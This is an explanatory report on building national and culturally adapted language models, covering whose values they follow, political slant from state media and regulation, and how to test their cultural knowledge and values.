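Without distillation, many languages would realistically have no assistant. AfriqueLLM, for example, had no instruction tuning. A farmer who needs advice on a crop disease in Hausa is better off with a slightly American answer than with none. Foreign assumptions also do little harm in arithmetic, spelling or code. Gala and colleagues, however, avoided the outputs of commercial models because of the cost and because the licences restrict what others may do with the result. Open-weight teachers such as Gemma have since removed much of this difficulty.

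The argument for distillation is weakest for the languages that most need help. The teacher model has to write the language well, and GPT-4o often failed to do so in Fon or Bambara. Even in Japanese, a good teacher was hard to pick. Gemma scored only 0.3 points higher than the much larger Llama on the conversation test, but Swallow scored 6.23 when trained on Gemma's output and 5.18 when trained on Llama's. For a language that no model writes well, a project has to translate or pay writers.

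Most projects can combine sources. They can translate or distil the examples on mathematics, code and document editing, and spend their money on a few thousand local answers about family, money, religion, illness and work. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that projects should choose the writers of those answers carefully. On questions that the training data covered, the models usually gave the majority's answer more often than the examples did. If 70 percent of the writers tell a bride to give way to her father, the finished assistant may say so nearly every time.

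## Deciding whose values the model should follow: publics, experts or the state

Choosing who writes a model's example answers and who judges answers in preference training means choosing the model's values. A project can make this choice deliberately by surveying the population, consulting a panel, writing a charter, or following the law or a religious authority. Otherwise the choice is left to the developer's staff and the makers of any preference data or scoring model they reuse, as happened with Amália.

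### A survey of the public in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka has no official list of national values, so Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues drew one up from a survey for *LKValues* (2026). They started with 51 candidate values, some from international questionnaires such as the World Values Survey and others suggested by language models. Over 30 days, 205 volunteers answered 41 questions online in Sinhala, Tamil or English. The team kept the 40 values that more than half of the volunteers endorsed.

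The sample is small for this purpose. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points at the 85 percent confidence level the team used, and about 7 points at the more usual 95 percent. A value with 54 percent support in the survey may therefore lack majority support in the country. The real uncertainty is larger, because the respondents chose to take part and few came from some ethnic and religious groups.

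Even with a perfect sample, the majority rule could drop values that a whole minority holds. Suppose a minority makes up a quarter of the population. A value held by the whole minority and 30 percent of everyone else is dropped because it has only 47.5 percent support, while one held by 70 percent of the majority and nobody in the minority stays, with 52.5 percent. Muthugala and colleagues considered a stricter threshold, but it would have excluded still more values that vary between communities.

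An American model, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, then interpreted the list. It sorted 73,068 Sri Lankan news reports by value and turned the 46,717 relevant ones into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how it supports a value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions. There is no Tamil version, although the survey was open to Tamil speakers and Tamil is the first language of roughly a quarter of Sri Lankans. Because each explanation supports a single value, the scenarios don't train the model to weigh one value against another, which people asking for advice usually need.

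The team tested models on 1,000 items, each a choice of which of two statements is justifiable. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 4B, a small Alibaba model, from 61.0 to 86.3 percent. Some of this gain came from learning the answer format, since 18 percent of the untrained model's answers were unusable. If the test counts those as wrong, about 75 percent of the model's usable answers were already right before training. Training on the same data lowered the accuracy of a model from the Canadian company Cohere from 73.4 to 56.9 percent.

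Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3 percent with no Sri Lankan training. Asking models to apply Sri Lankan values instead of universal ones also made little difference to their answers. The list of Sri Lankan values includes health, generosity, hospitality and determination, which most people anywhere would endorse. Sri Lankans probably differ from others, and from one another, in which of these they put first. The survey's yes-or-no threshold discards those differences.

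### A panel in the United States and a charter in Switzerland

People can also propose the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans suggested and voted on rules for an Anthropic model. The organisers left out statements that had little support or that divided the opinion groups. The excluded statements included one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The finished document therefore gave no guidance on this disagreement, and the model's answers to such questions would have to come from its earlier training.

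In Switzerland, the developers of Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, wrote the model's principles before consulting the public. Their Swiss AI Charter has 11 articles informed by neutrality, federalism, consensus-building and other Swiss traditions. They asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, agreement averaged 97.3 percent and was lowest, at 92.6 percent, for an article about educating users without giving licensed professional advice.

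Such high agreement shows that the charter is acceptable in Switzerland, but not that its values are distinctively Swiss. Nobody asked people in other countries, who would probably also want a chatbot to write clearly and prevent harm. When respondents ranked the articles, they put verified facts and sound reasoning first and collective decision-making, perhaps the article closest to Swiss political tradition, near the bottom. Broad wording also hides disagreement, since two people who want a model to handle conflicts of values openly can still want different answers about assisted suicide.

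The charter affects Apertus through another model's judgments. For controversial topics, the team gave the full charter to a judge model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which rated answers from 1 to 9. Each answer's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. An answer with a 60 percent probability of a 7, 30 percent of an 8 and 10 percent of a 5 would score 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.1. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs.

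Training rewards an answer according to its rank among ten that Apertus generated for the same prompt. An answer that scores at least as well as seven of the ten gets a reward of 0.7. The best of the ten gets the full reward even if none of them follows the charter. Answers from other models in the training set can introduce new tendencies, but the method is better at strengthening those Apertus already has.

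For uncontroversial topics, the team used a ready-made scoring model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Slides from May (Schlag, 2026) describe several open-weight models scoring answers against the charter, still without direct human feedback. So Swiss residents approved the charter's wording, but models built outside the project determined how it applied in each case. An inexpensive check would be to have a few hundred residents rate the answers Qwen rated and see where the ratings differ.

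### Islamic and national values in the Gulf

The Gulf states have four main model families. Their developers all want better Arabic, but they differ in how they treat religion and local custom.

| Model | Developer | Starting model | Main route for local values | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | From scratch | Arabic text in later versions | Falcon-H1 Arabic, January |
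| Jais | G42, the AI university MBZUAI and the American company Cerebras | From scratch | Arabic text, safety examples and filters | Jais 2 report, August |
| ALLaM | Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority; now Humain | Llama 2, and from scratch | Arabic text and assistant training | Humain presented a separate Arabic model, built by MiniMax, in September |
| Fanar | Qatar Computing Research Institute | From scratch, and Google's Gemma 2 | Look-up of religious texts, and a culture filter | Qatar seeking more Arabic data and staff |

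Falcon's developer belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, but it trained the first versions in 2023 mostly on English web pages and began Arabic versions later. Jais was bilingual from the start. Its first version was trained on 395 billion tokens, including 116 billion (29 percent) in Arabic. To control its answers, the developers added examples of requests to decline, a hate-speech detector and a keyword filter. These can stop a model from offending local users but can't teach it local norms, such as how a family in Sharjah would settle a quarrel.

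Saudi Arabia's Humain presents its ALLaM chatbot as fluent in Islamic culture and values as well as in Arabic. But Muslims disagree about law and practice, so someone has to decide whose interpretation a model with Islamic values should follow. For example, the Hanafi school of Sunni law lets an adult woman conclude her own marriage contract, while the other three Sunni schools require her guardian to do it.

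Fanar makes that decision easier to inspect. It sends religious questions to a separate system, which looks up passages in a collection of Islamic texts and bases the answer on them. A user can check the passages, and the developers can change the collection without retraining the model. But whoever chooses the collection still decides which scholars the answers rely on. If it contains only one school's rulings on marriage, the user will get that school's answer and may not learn that there are others.

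The Fanar team also built FanarGuard, a filter that rates answers for harmlessness and for how well they fit Arab culture. A panel of language models scored its more than 460,000 training examples, and people rated the answers in a smaller test set. Models from elsewhere also supplied the automatic feedback on local cultural fit that was used to train AceGPT, an Arabic model.

Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026) reports that Qatari officials want AI that reflects the Arabic language and Qatar's identity, but Arabic training data and skilled staff are scarce. Qatar is looking for outside help with this shortage. The Qatar Foundation has agreed with Scale AI, an American data company, to study the ethics of AI and its connections with Arabic culture.

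Citizens make up only about one in eight residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so a survey there would not settle whose values a model should follow. The most common views in a sample of residents might be those of South Asian workers, while a sample of citizens would leave out most of the model's users. Governments that speak of national identity have in effect chosen the citizens' values, and this choice should be stated in the model's public description.

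### China's rules and the tests behind them

Chinese law requires AI services offered to the public to uphold the core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also forbid content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

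These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not a company's internal use of a model or a foreign developer who downloads one. However, the effects of training a model to comply with them remain in its weights, so a project in Cairo or Singapore that builds on Qwen may inherit some of those effects.

Words such as "harmony" are too vague to test, so a technical document turns them into procedures. The national cybersecurity standards committee issued it in February 2024 as TC260-003, and a national standard with the same general approach took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks and sets these checks:

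| What the provider checks | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Each source of training text | Reject it if more than 5 percent is illegal or harmful |
| List of blocked keywords | At least 10,000 |
| Sample of at least 1,000 general test questions | At least 90 percent acceptable answers |
| Sample of at least 300 questions that the model should refuse | At least 95 percent refused |
| Sample of at least 300 questions that the model should answer | No more than 5 percent refused |

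The last requirement affects a model's values the most. The questions the model must answer include some on China's political system, history and customs, so a developer has to teach it acceptable answers and can't pass by making it refuse everything about politics.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 political questions. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer roughly a third of the questions, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent.

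A slanted answer is harder for a user to notice than a refusal. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared how Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English described political figures. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The figures the Chinese models treated more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

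A model's political slant can persist across languages. Messing, a political scientist at New York University, compared nine current models in pairs within each language and ranked them by how favourable their answers were to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable in both Chinese and English, and its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Developers who use DeepSeek to write example answers in another language should therefore check them for political content as well as fluency.

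### Official views without any instruction

A model can pick up a government's views even if its developer does not want to promote them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced how this happens in China. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 from an app that teaches Communist Party thought. Then they searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages that also appeared in these articles.

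About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese text but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the wording. Blocking official websites would therefore miss most of the matching documents.

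To measure the effect, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining copies of Meta's Llama 2 13B on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or general Chinese web text. They then gave every copy the same kind of assistant training in English. After a copy had trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answer in Chinese was more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The other texts had a weaker effect in the same direction.

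In one example, when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did a copy trained on 64,000 general web documents, but a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Some of the effect carried over to other languages, especially Japanese and Chinese in traditional characters, which share many tokens with the training text. A national project that trains on its state news agency's archive may be changing its model in the same way, with far more text.

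The behaviour of commercial models fits this explanation. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing each answer's original language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for questions about other subjects.

The team then looked at 37 countries that each have at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. In those with less press freedom, models praised the government more in the local language than in English. Messing, one of the study's authors, reran the comparison on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. This evidence is only correlational, since countries with a free press also differ in wealth, history and the amount of text online. The Llama experiment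 makes state media a more convincing explanation, though nobody outside the companies can repeat it with commercial models' training data. Arabic is spoken in too many countries for this method, so the result can't be applied directly to the Gulf models.

### Whether models reflect their makers

Buyl and colleagues studied 19 models from eight countries. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. They then showed the model its own description in a new conversation and asked how favourably the writer seemed to view the figure. This avoids asking a model for its opinions directly and resembles how people look someone up. The figures carried 61 tags for political positions, such as support for the European Union, so the team could compare average ratings by position.

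The main pattern accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation and ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Two Arabic-oriented models, Jais and Saudi Arabia's Silma, were at the conservative end. Models from Arab countries rated figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups less favourably than other models did. A second pattern, accounting for 11.3 percent, separated criticism of China from support for free markets and a world with several centres of power. Answers also varied with the language of the question, and these differences resembled those between regions.

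Models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures linked to inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those linked to national sovereignty and central authority. In China, Alibaba's model favoured sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's favoured central planning. The language of the training text can't explain these differences, because each pair answered in the same language. They could come from the choice of texts, the example answers or the judges, all of which a developer controls.

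Silma is the most interesting case for a national project because its developers built it from Google's Gemma 2. Gemini, another Google model, was close to the progressive end of the scale and Silma was at the other end, so later training may have moved Silma a long way from its base. But the study did not include Gemma. Testing Gemma 2 the same way would show how much of Silma's position came from its Saudi developers.

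The design has weaknesses. Each model rated its own descriptions, so a model that rates mild praise as neutral would look more critical than it is. American and other Western figures were overrepresented, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The team did not try to identify causes, so "reflect" in the study's title means only that a model's leanings resemble those usually associated with its maker. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports on the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the same number of models and figures. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved".

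### More variety abroad, less at home

Buyl and colleagues argue that if no model is neutral, more models from more places should widen the range of views available. They consider competition between viewpoints healthy for democracy and suggest that their results may persuade governments to support home-grown models. De Bie compares AI with the press, where democracies protect competition instead of requiring every newspaper to be neutral.

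Critics reply that a national model replaces a foreign company's default with a government's and presents it as the view of the whole country. Both sides can be right. For example, if 60 percent of people in country A and 30 percent in country B think young adults should defer to their parents, a foreign model that recommends independence suits 40 percent of people in A and 70 percent in B. If each country instead builds a model that follows its majority, the figures become 60 and 70 percent. The two models give different advice and suit more people overall, but the 40 percent in A who favor independence lose advice that suits them unless they can still use another model.

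The main difference between China and the United States is whether people can turn to other models. Google and xAI also chose their models' values without asking the public, and those choices affect people in countries that had no say in them. But an American who dislikes Gemini's view of a politician can ask Grok. In China, the law applies the same political limits to every AI service offered to the public, and the main foreign services are not officially available. Baidu's and Alibaba's models still differ on economic and social matters. The rules mainly reduce variety on the question of who should govern, where a government has the strongest interest in limiting it.

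Like governments, Sri Lanka's researchers and the American panel hid disagreement, the researchers by using a majority threshold and the panel by dropping the statements on which people were divided. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep such disagreements visible, using Denmark as an example. Its document would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would give the minority's wording equal standing beside the main wording and note who supports it and why.

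A disagreement would count as contested only if it survived informed discussion, came from a recognisable group and concerned values, since evidence can settle a dispute over facts. A model could then explain both positions, use the main one by default while offering the other, or leave the decision to a person. The record would also make domination easier to detect, because anyone could see if one community's wording ended up as the minority version in every revision.

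The proposal depends heavily on who sits on the deciding committee. In a computer simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, the document stayed stable even when half of the participating citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee acted in good faith. A government that appoints the whole committee could easily break that condition. The simulation also can't show whether training would make a model present both positions fairly.

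LKValues would be a good place to try it. The survey left out 11 candidate values that did not win a majority. A second survey with enough Tamil and Muslim respondents could show whether any of those values has strong support in one community. Any that do could go into the training data as minority positions.

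## Testing cultural knowledge

Cultural knowledge is easier to test than cultural values because most questions about a society's history, institutions and manners have right answers. Explaining a good score is harder. A model may do well on Korean questions because its developers used a lot of Korean text or because it is large and does well on everything, and only the first explanation supports building a national model.

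### Exams, manners, ratings and stories

Researchers mainly use four methods, and Chae and colleagues used all of them in their study of sovereign models. The examples are theirs.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Which was not one of the four main holidays of Joseon Korea: Dano, Chilseok, Hansik or Chuseok? (Chilseok) | Mostly textbook facts, and public questions can end up in training data |
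| Questions about everyday practice | What should a guest wear to a Korean wedding? | Practice varies with region, age and class |
| Ratings by native speakers | Koreans score the wedding advice from 1 to 5 | Few raters, who often disagree |
| Story writing | Continue a passage from Pak Kyongni's novel *The Land*, set in 1940 | Raters may reward good prose more than good knowledge |

Exams are popular because a program can mark them, but they test a narrower range of skills than their length suggests. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks, including CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture. Recalling a fact or rule was enough to answer 61 percent of the questions. Only 16 percent required a choice between competing rules, and most of those came from professional licensing exams. Users often need more than recall.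 For example, a junior employee who can't attend the boss's wedding may know that Korean wedding guests give cash but still has to work out how much to send.

Kim and colleagues also produced 287 harder questions that rest on the same knowledge as existing ones, and gave them to three Korean models (K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open). The share of errors that came from misapplying knowledge rose from 37 to 77 percent. Such errors persisted even when the models received the relevant facts, so more Korean text alone would probably not fix them. The new questions aren't a fair way to rank Korean models against foreign ones, because the team built them from questions that at least two of these three models had got wrong.

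### Why translated exams fail

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test translated from English into Thai. The model has to decide whether "I'll be quick with that part" follows from "I'll hurry over that part". It can get this right in Thai without having read anything about Thailand. This may be why the Swallow team found that scores on translated tests mostly follow a model's ability in English.

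*SEA-NLI* has a question of the same form that does require local knowledge. Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall. Did he buy bedding? He didn't, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

Translating that question changes how hard it is. Thais call the fruit *mon thong* and recognise the name, while the literal English translation makes the mistake more likely. A model may therefore do better on it in Thai than in English simply because the Thai wording is easier, which complicates any comparison between languages.

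### Ten models and six countries

Chae and colleagues collected 787 multiple-choice questions, 100 to 227 for each country, mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil-service exams. They ran every model five times, and the table gives the average percentage of right answers. The first four models are large, and the other six have about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

| Model (country) | US | France | China | Korea | Thailand | Norway |
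|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | 100.0 | 98.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-123B (France) | 99.0 | 95.2 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2-72B (China) | 99.0 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korea) | 85.0 | 90.5 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (US) | 97.0 | 81.9 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
| Ministral 8B (France) | 92.0 | 86.7 | 55.0 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 53.5 |
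| Qwen2 7B (China) | 95.0 | 89.5 | 85.3 | 42.8 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| EXAONE 3 7.8B (Korea) | 91.0 | 69.5 | 53.2 | 44.8 | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| Typhoon 8B (Thailand) | 93.0 | 85.7 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 45.8 | 61.4 |
| Nordic-Llama 8B (Sweden) | 83.0 | 73.3 | 30.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 61.4 |

GPT-4o got 127 of the 145 Korean questions right and Naver's HyperCLOVA X got 104, a gap too large to be chance. But HyperCLOVA X beat Alibaba's Qwen2-72B by the same margin, and Mistral-123B by nearly as much.

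GPT-4o's lead in Korean partly reflects its strength across all countries. One way to adjust for this is to subtract each model's average score for the other five countries from its Korean score. By this measure, HyperCLOVA X scores 4 points higher on Korean than on the other countries, while GPT-4o scores 2 points lower, Mistral-123B 23 lower and Qwen2-72B 27 lower. Korean training seems to have given HyperCLOVA X an advantage, but GPT-4o's greater general ability outweighed it. The raw scores are more useful to a ministry choosing an assistant, and the adjusted scores to a developer deciding whether to buy more Korean text.

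Model size distorts the comparison in the same way, so comparing a small national model with a large foreign one reveals little about the value of local training. LG's EXAONE 3, with 7.8 billion parameters, got only three more Korean questions right than the similar-sized Qwen2. LG's next version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 75.2 percent, while Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta did not build for Korea, scored 73.0 percent.

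Outside the United States, China was the only country where a domestic model came first, by four questions out of 109. Qwen2's small version scored the same there as one ten times its size. Since the Chinese questions came from a public benchmark, Alibaba's training data may have contained similar exam material. Across all ten models, accuracy averaged 77.3 percent on home-country questions and 65.0 percent on the rest. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108), and the American models' home test was an easy citizenship exam.

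Fifteen native speakers, two or three per country, then rated answers without knowing which model had written them. For cultural fit, the Korean raters gave HyperCLOVA X's story 4.7 out of 5 and GPT-4o's 4.3. Three people rated one story by each model, so the difference is one point from one rater. GPT-4o's story scored the same or higher on the other four criteria, including fluency and coherence. For answers to everyday Korean questions, GPT-4o scored 4.8 for cultural fit and HyperCLOVA X scored 4.3.

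The raters' comments are more informative than these averages. EXAONE, one of the study's two Korean models, advised guests at a Korean wedding to wear traditional dress, which guests don't normally do. HyperCLOVA X, the other Korean model, gave similar advice.

### Testing a model against its own base

Developers built two of the study's models, the Thai model Typhoon and Nordic-Llama, from Llama 3 8B. Comparing each with Llama 3 largely removes the effects of size and general ability. Typhoon scored 45.8 percent on the Thai questions and Llama 3 scored 47.1, a gap of three questions. Nordic-Llama scored 61.4 percent on the Norwegian questions and Llama 3 scored 62.4, a gap of one question. The extra training therefore made no measurable difference to local knowledge. Typhoon also got the same score as Nordic-Llama on the Norwegian questions.

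Over a fifth of the Thai questions were about mathematics, science and other general subjects. Without them, Typhoon was still behind, with 50.9 percent against 53.7 percent. Nordic-Llama lost much of Llama 3's ability to answer questions about other regions, with scores falling from 47 to 22 percent on Thailand and from 38 to 23 percent on Korea. Random guessing would score 25 percent on questions with four options.

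Typhoon's training improved its Thai. The two Thai raters gave its everyday answers 3.0 for fluency and Llama 3's 1.0, but for cultural fit they gave Typhoon 3.0 and Llama 3 3.5. Two raters are very few, but Germany's Soofi S showed the same pattern. Its German improved a lot and its knowledge of Germany only a little.

Chae and colleagues compared each adapted model with Meta's instruction-tuned assistant, so differences in instruction tuning may have hidden some gain in knowledge. The result also does not apply to all adapted models, since Swallow gained 17 to 26 points over Llama 2 on questions about Japan.

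### Results for newer models

All ten models date from 2024, and their developers have since released stronger ones. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) reports that Naver's newer model scored 75.2 percent on the full CLIcK test, the source of Chae and colleagues' Korean questions. LG's similarly sized EXAONE 4.0 scored 73.1. The same table lists two scores for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, 62.4 and 72.3, so Naver's model leads it by about 3 or 13 points, depending on which score is used.

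Results depend heavily on the choice of test. On HAE-RAE, another test of Korean culture, Naver's model scored 87.4 and EXAONE 64.3, although the two were almost level on CLIcK. Naver had already used both tests for an earlier model in *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), so the company had time to find and correct its weaknesses on them.

Other Korean developers also report that their models lead. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Upstage's model the highest Korean average in a comparison that includes Anthropic's and OpenAI's fast, cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but not their strongest ones. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that KT's model has the best overall results on Korean society and culture, based partly on private tests that KT wrote, one with scholars at Korea University. Keeping the tests private stops rivals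 from training on them, but outsiders can't check the results, and the questions may favour subjects in KT's training data, as with Latam-GPT.

Korean models do well in these results against rivals of similar size or price, but the results can't show whether the 2024 gap between HyperCLOVA X and the best American model has closed.

### Evidence that regional training helps

The clearest evidence that regional training adds knowledge comes from *SEA-NLI*, which covers eight Southeast Asian countries. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentence pairs from Wikipedia topics. Chomphooyod and colleagues discarded pairs that could be solved by matching words or by a reasoning model with little knowledge of the region. Twenty-seven local annotators checked the pairs and corrected about 9 percent of the labels. The hard set consists of 717 pairs that passed the filters only after being rewritten.

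The study's 17 models include two SEA-LION models and the models they were adapted from. The table shows the change in score from the unadapted model, in points on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row shows the original Gemma with a short summary of the topic and a cultural role added to its instructions.

| Change | Normal set, local languages | Normal set, English | Hard set, local languages | Hard set, English |
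|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, adapted as SEA-LION | +2.7 | +4.0 | +4.9 | +5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, adapted as SEA-LION | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, given a summary | +2.8 | +4.4 | +0.7 | +1.6 |

The small model gained about 5 points on the hard set. It gained at least as much in English as in the local languages, so the improvement did not come only from better Thai or Burmese. The large model's gains were small enough to be chance. Giving it a summary of the topic helped more than the regional training did in three of the four columns and equally in the other. The summaries were unusually helpful because GPT-5.2 had written the questions from them, but a model that can look up local texts might get some of the same benefit. Several team members work at AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION, so an independent replication would be worthwhile.

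*MSQA* (2026) tested models on questions drawn from native-language sources. The French-oriented CroissantLLM answered 13.1 percent correctly, and Alibaba's Qwen3 answered 3.6 percent correctly. Both models have 1.7 billion parameters, but they don't share a base model, so differences other than French training text may contribute to the gap.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate knowledge from command of the language in about 80 models and 13 languages. They used questions about the local culture and neutral ones that need no local knowledge, and put both kinds to each model in the local language and in English. They then calculated:

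knowledge gap = (local − English on cultural questions) − (local − English on neutral questions)

Each term is the model's ability on a log-odds scale, adjusted for question difficulty. On neutral questions, ability was on average 0.79 lower in the local language than in English, enough to reduce a score of 80 percent to about 64 percent. After adjusting for this gap, models did better on cultural questions in the local language in 98 percent of cases. The advantage was larger for models built in the region, by 0.70 for Chinese, 0.60 for Arabic and 0.30 for French.

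This method measures which language a model can best use its knowledge in, not how much it knows. It also assumes that translating a question doesn't change its difficulty. If cultural questions often get harder in English, as the durian question does, part of the advantage comes from the translation. Adapted Greek and Polish models gained compared with the average general model, but adapted Arabic and Persian models did not.

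A model that shows good cultural knowledge may still not give useful help. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user reveals the situation gradually. In one, a Malaysian Chinese father arranging a wedding tea ceremony at a hotel mentions only in his third message that he will bring incense, which raises a fire risk. GPT-5 mini scored the assistants, and its ratings were within one point of the human consensus 90 percent of the time.

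In conversations in local languages, an 8-billion-parameter SEA-LION model averaged 2.76 out of 5, compared with 2.46 for Llama 3.1 8B. SEA-LION's lead came almost entirely from honesty and avoiding harm, and its answers were no more helpful than Llama's. On multiple-choice tests of culture, SEA-LION scored 48.8 percent and Llama scored 56.1 percent. The two models were probably built on different base models. A team that relied on only one of these tests could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

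These results suggest that regional training helps most when the base model is small or has little knowledge of the region. As base models improve, training on the same local text will probably add less knowledge.

### Western names in local-language text

Association tests measure which names, foods and places a model produces when nobody has asked it about culture. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, took sentences from Arabic social media posts and removed a name, dish, drink or other item. They then compared the probabilities that 16 models gave to Arab and Western replacements:

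score = pairs in which the Western item is more probable ÷ all pairs of one Arab and one Western item

The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the Western item a higher probability than the Arab one. For example, two Arab and two Western drinks make four pairs, and if the Western drink is more probable in one of them, the score is 25 percent. In sentences that only an Arab item suits, the score should be close to zero, but most models scored 40 to 60 percent. A model would score about 50 percent if culture had no effect on its choices, so these models were closer to ignoring the context than to consistently favouring Western items.

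Models trained only on Arabic text also scored high. To find out why, Naous and colleagues trained simple models on six Arabic text collections and gave the models the same test. These models predict each word from the three before it. Arabic Wikipedia produced the most Western choices, followed by international news and general web pages. Local newspapers and tweets produced the fewest. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and many web pages are machine translations.

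Some of the difference comes from language rather than culture. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025), the gap between Arab and Western items was smaller in English than in Arabic. Many Arab names are also ordinary words, such as Karim, which means "generous", so a model has to distinguish between the two senses. This problem got worse with larger Arabic vocabularies, which developers add to reduce the computation needed.

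*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to nine Asian languages. Four multilingual models gave the Western item the higher probability in 30 to 40 percent of cases where only an Asian one was appropriate. They did so only slightly more often in sentences that suited either. Alibaba's Qwen did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but the study included no Japanese, Korean or Indian model. *Camellia* scores a name by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so names that the tokeniser splits into more pieces tend to get lower probabilities, whatever their culture.

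The Arabic results suggest that local newspapers are a better source of text about local life than Wikipedia, although state-controlled newspapers also bring in the government's views.

### A protocol for testing one's own model

1. Give the exact base model, the version after continued pretraining and the finished assistant the same questions in the same format.
2. Commission at least 1,000 unpublished questions from people of different regions, ages and religions, with everyday problems as well as facts. If exactly one of two models is right on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error for the difference in their scores is about 1.96 × √(0.2 ÷ *n*). This is 6 points for 200 questions and just under 3 for 1,000.
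3. Ask each question in the local language and in English, and have translators mark those that become easier or harder. A wrong answer in both languages suggests missing knowledge, while one in the local language alone suggests a problem with the language.
4. Add neutral questions, such as arithmetic and general science, to see whether the model has changed overall.
5. Test the best foreign model that users could choose instead and one of the same size. Also give the base model relevant local texts to consult. If this closes the gap, a searchable library may be a cheaper solution than more training.
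6. Ask about 30 local people to compare answers to everyday requests without knowing which model wrote them. With three raters, one person's change of a single point moves the average by 0.33, and with 30 by 0.03.
7. Run an association test with local and foreign names of similar frequency that the tokeniser splits into the same number of pieces.

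## Choosing a test of values

Unlike a question about Thai fruit, a question about abortion has no right answer. Testers therefore compare a model's answers about values with those of a population, usually by borrowing questions from surveys written for people. How they ask the questions can change the result as much as which model they test.

### The surveys behind the tests

The World Values Survey interviews representative samples of people about religion, family, work and politics. The University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* describes it as the largest non-commercial study of its kind. Together with its European counterpart, it interviewed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions between 2017 and 2022, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The next worldwide round began in January 2024. European interviews followed in December 2025, according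 to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. Until testers switch to the new data, a model's values may appear to differ from a country's partly because the country's values have changed since the last round.

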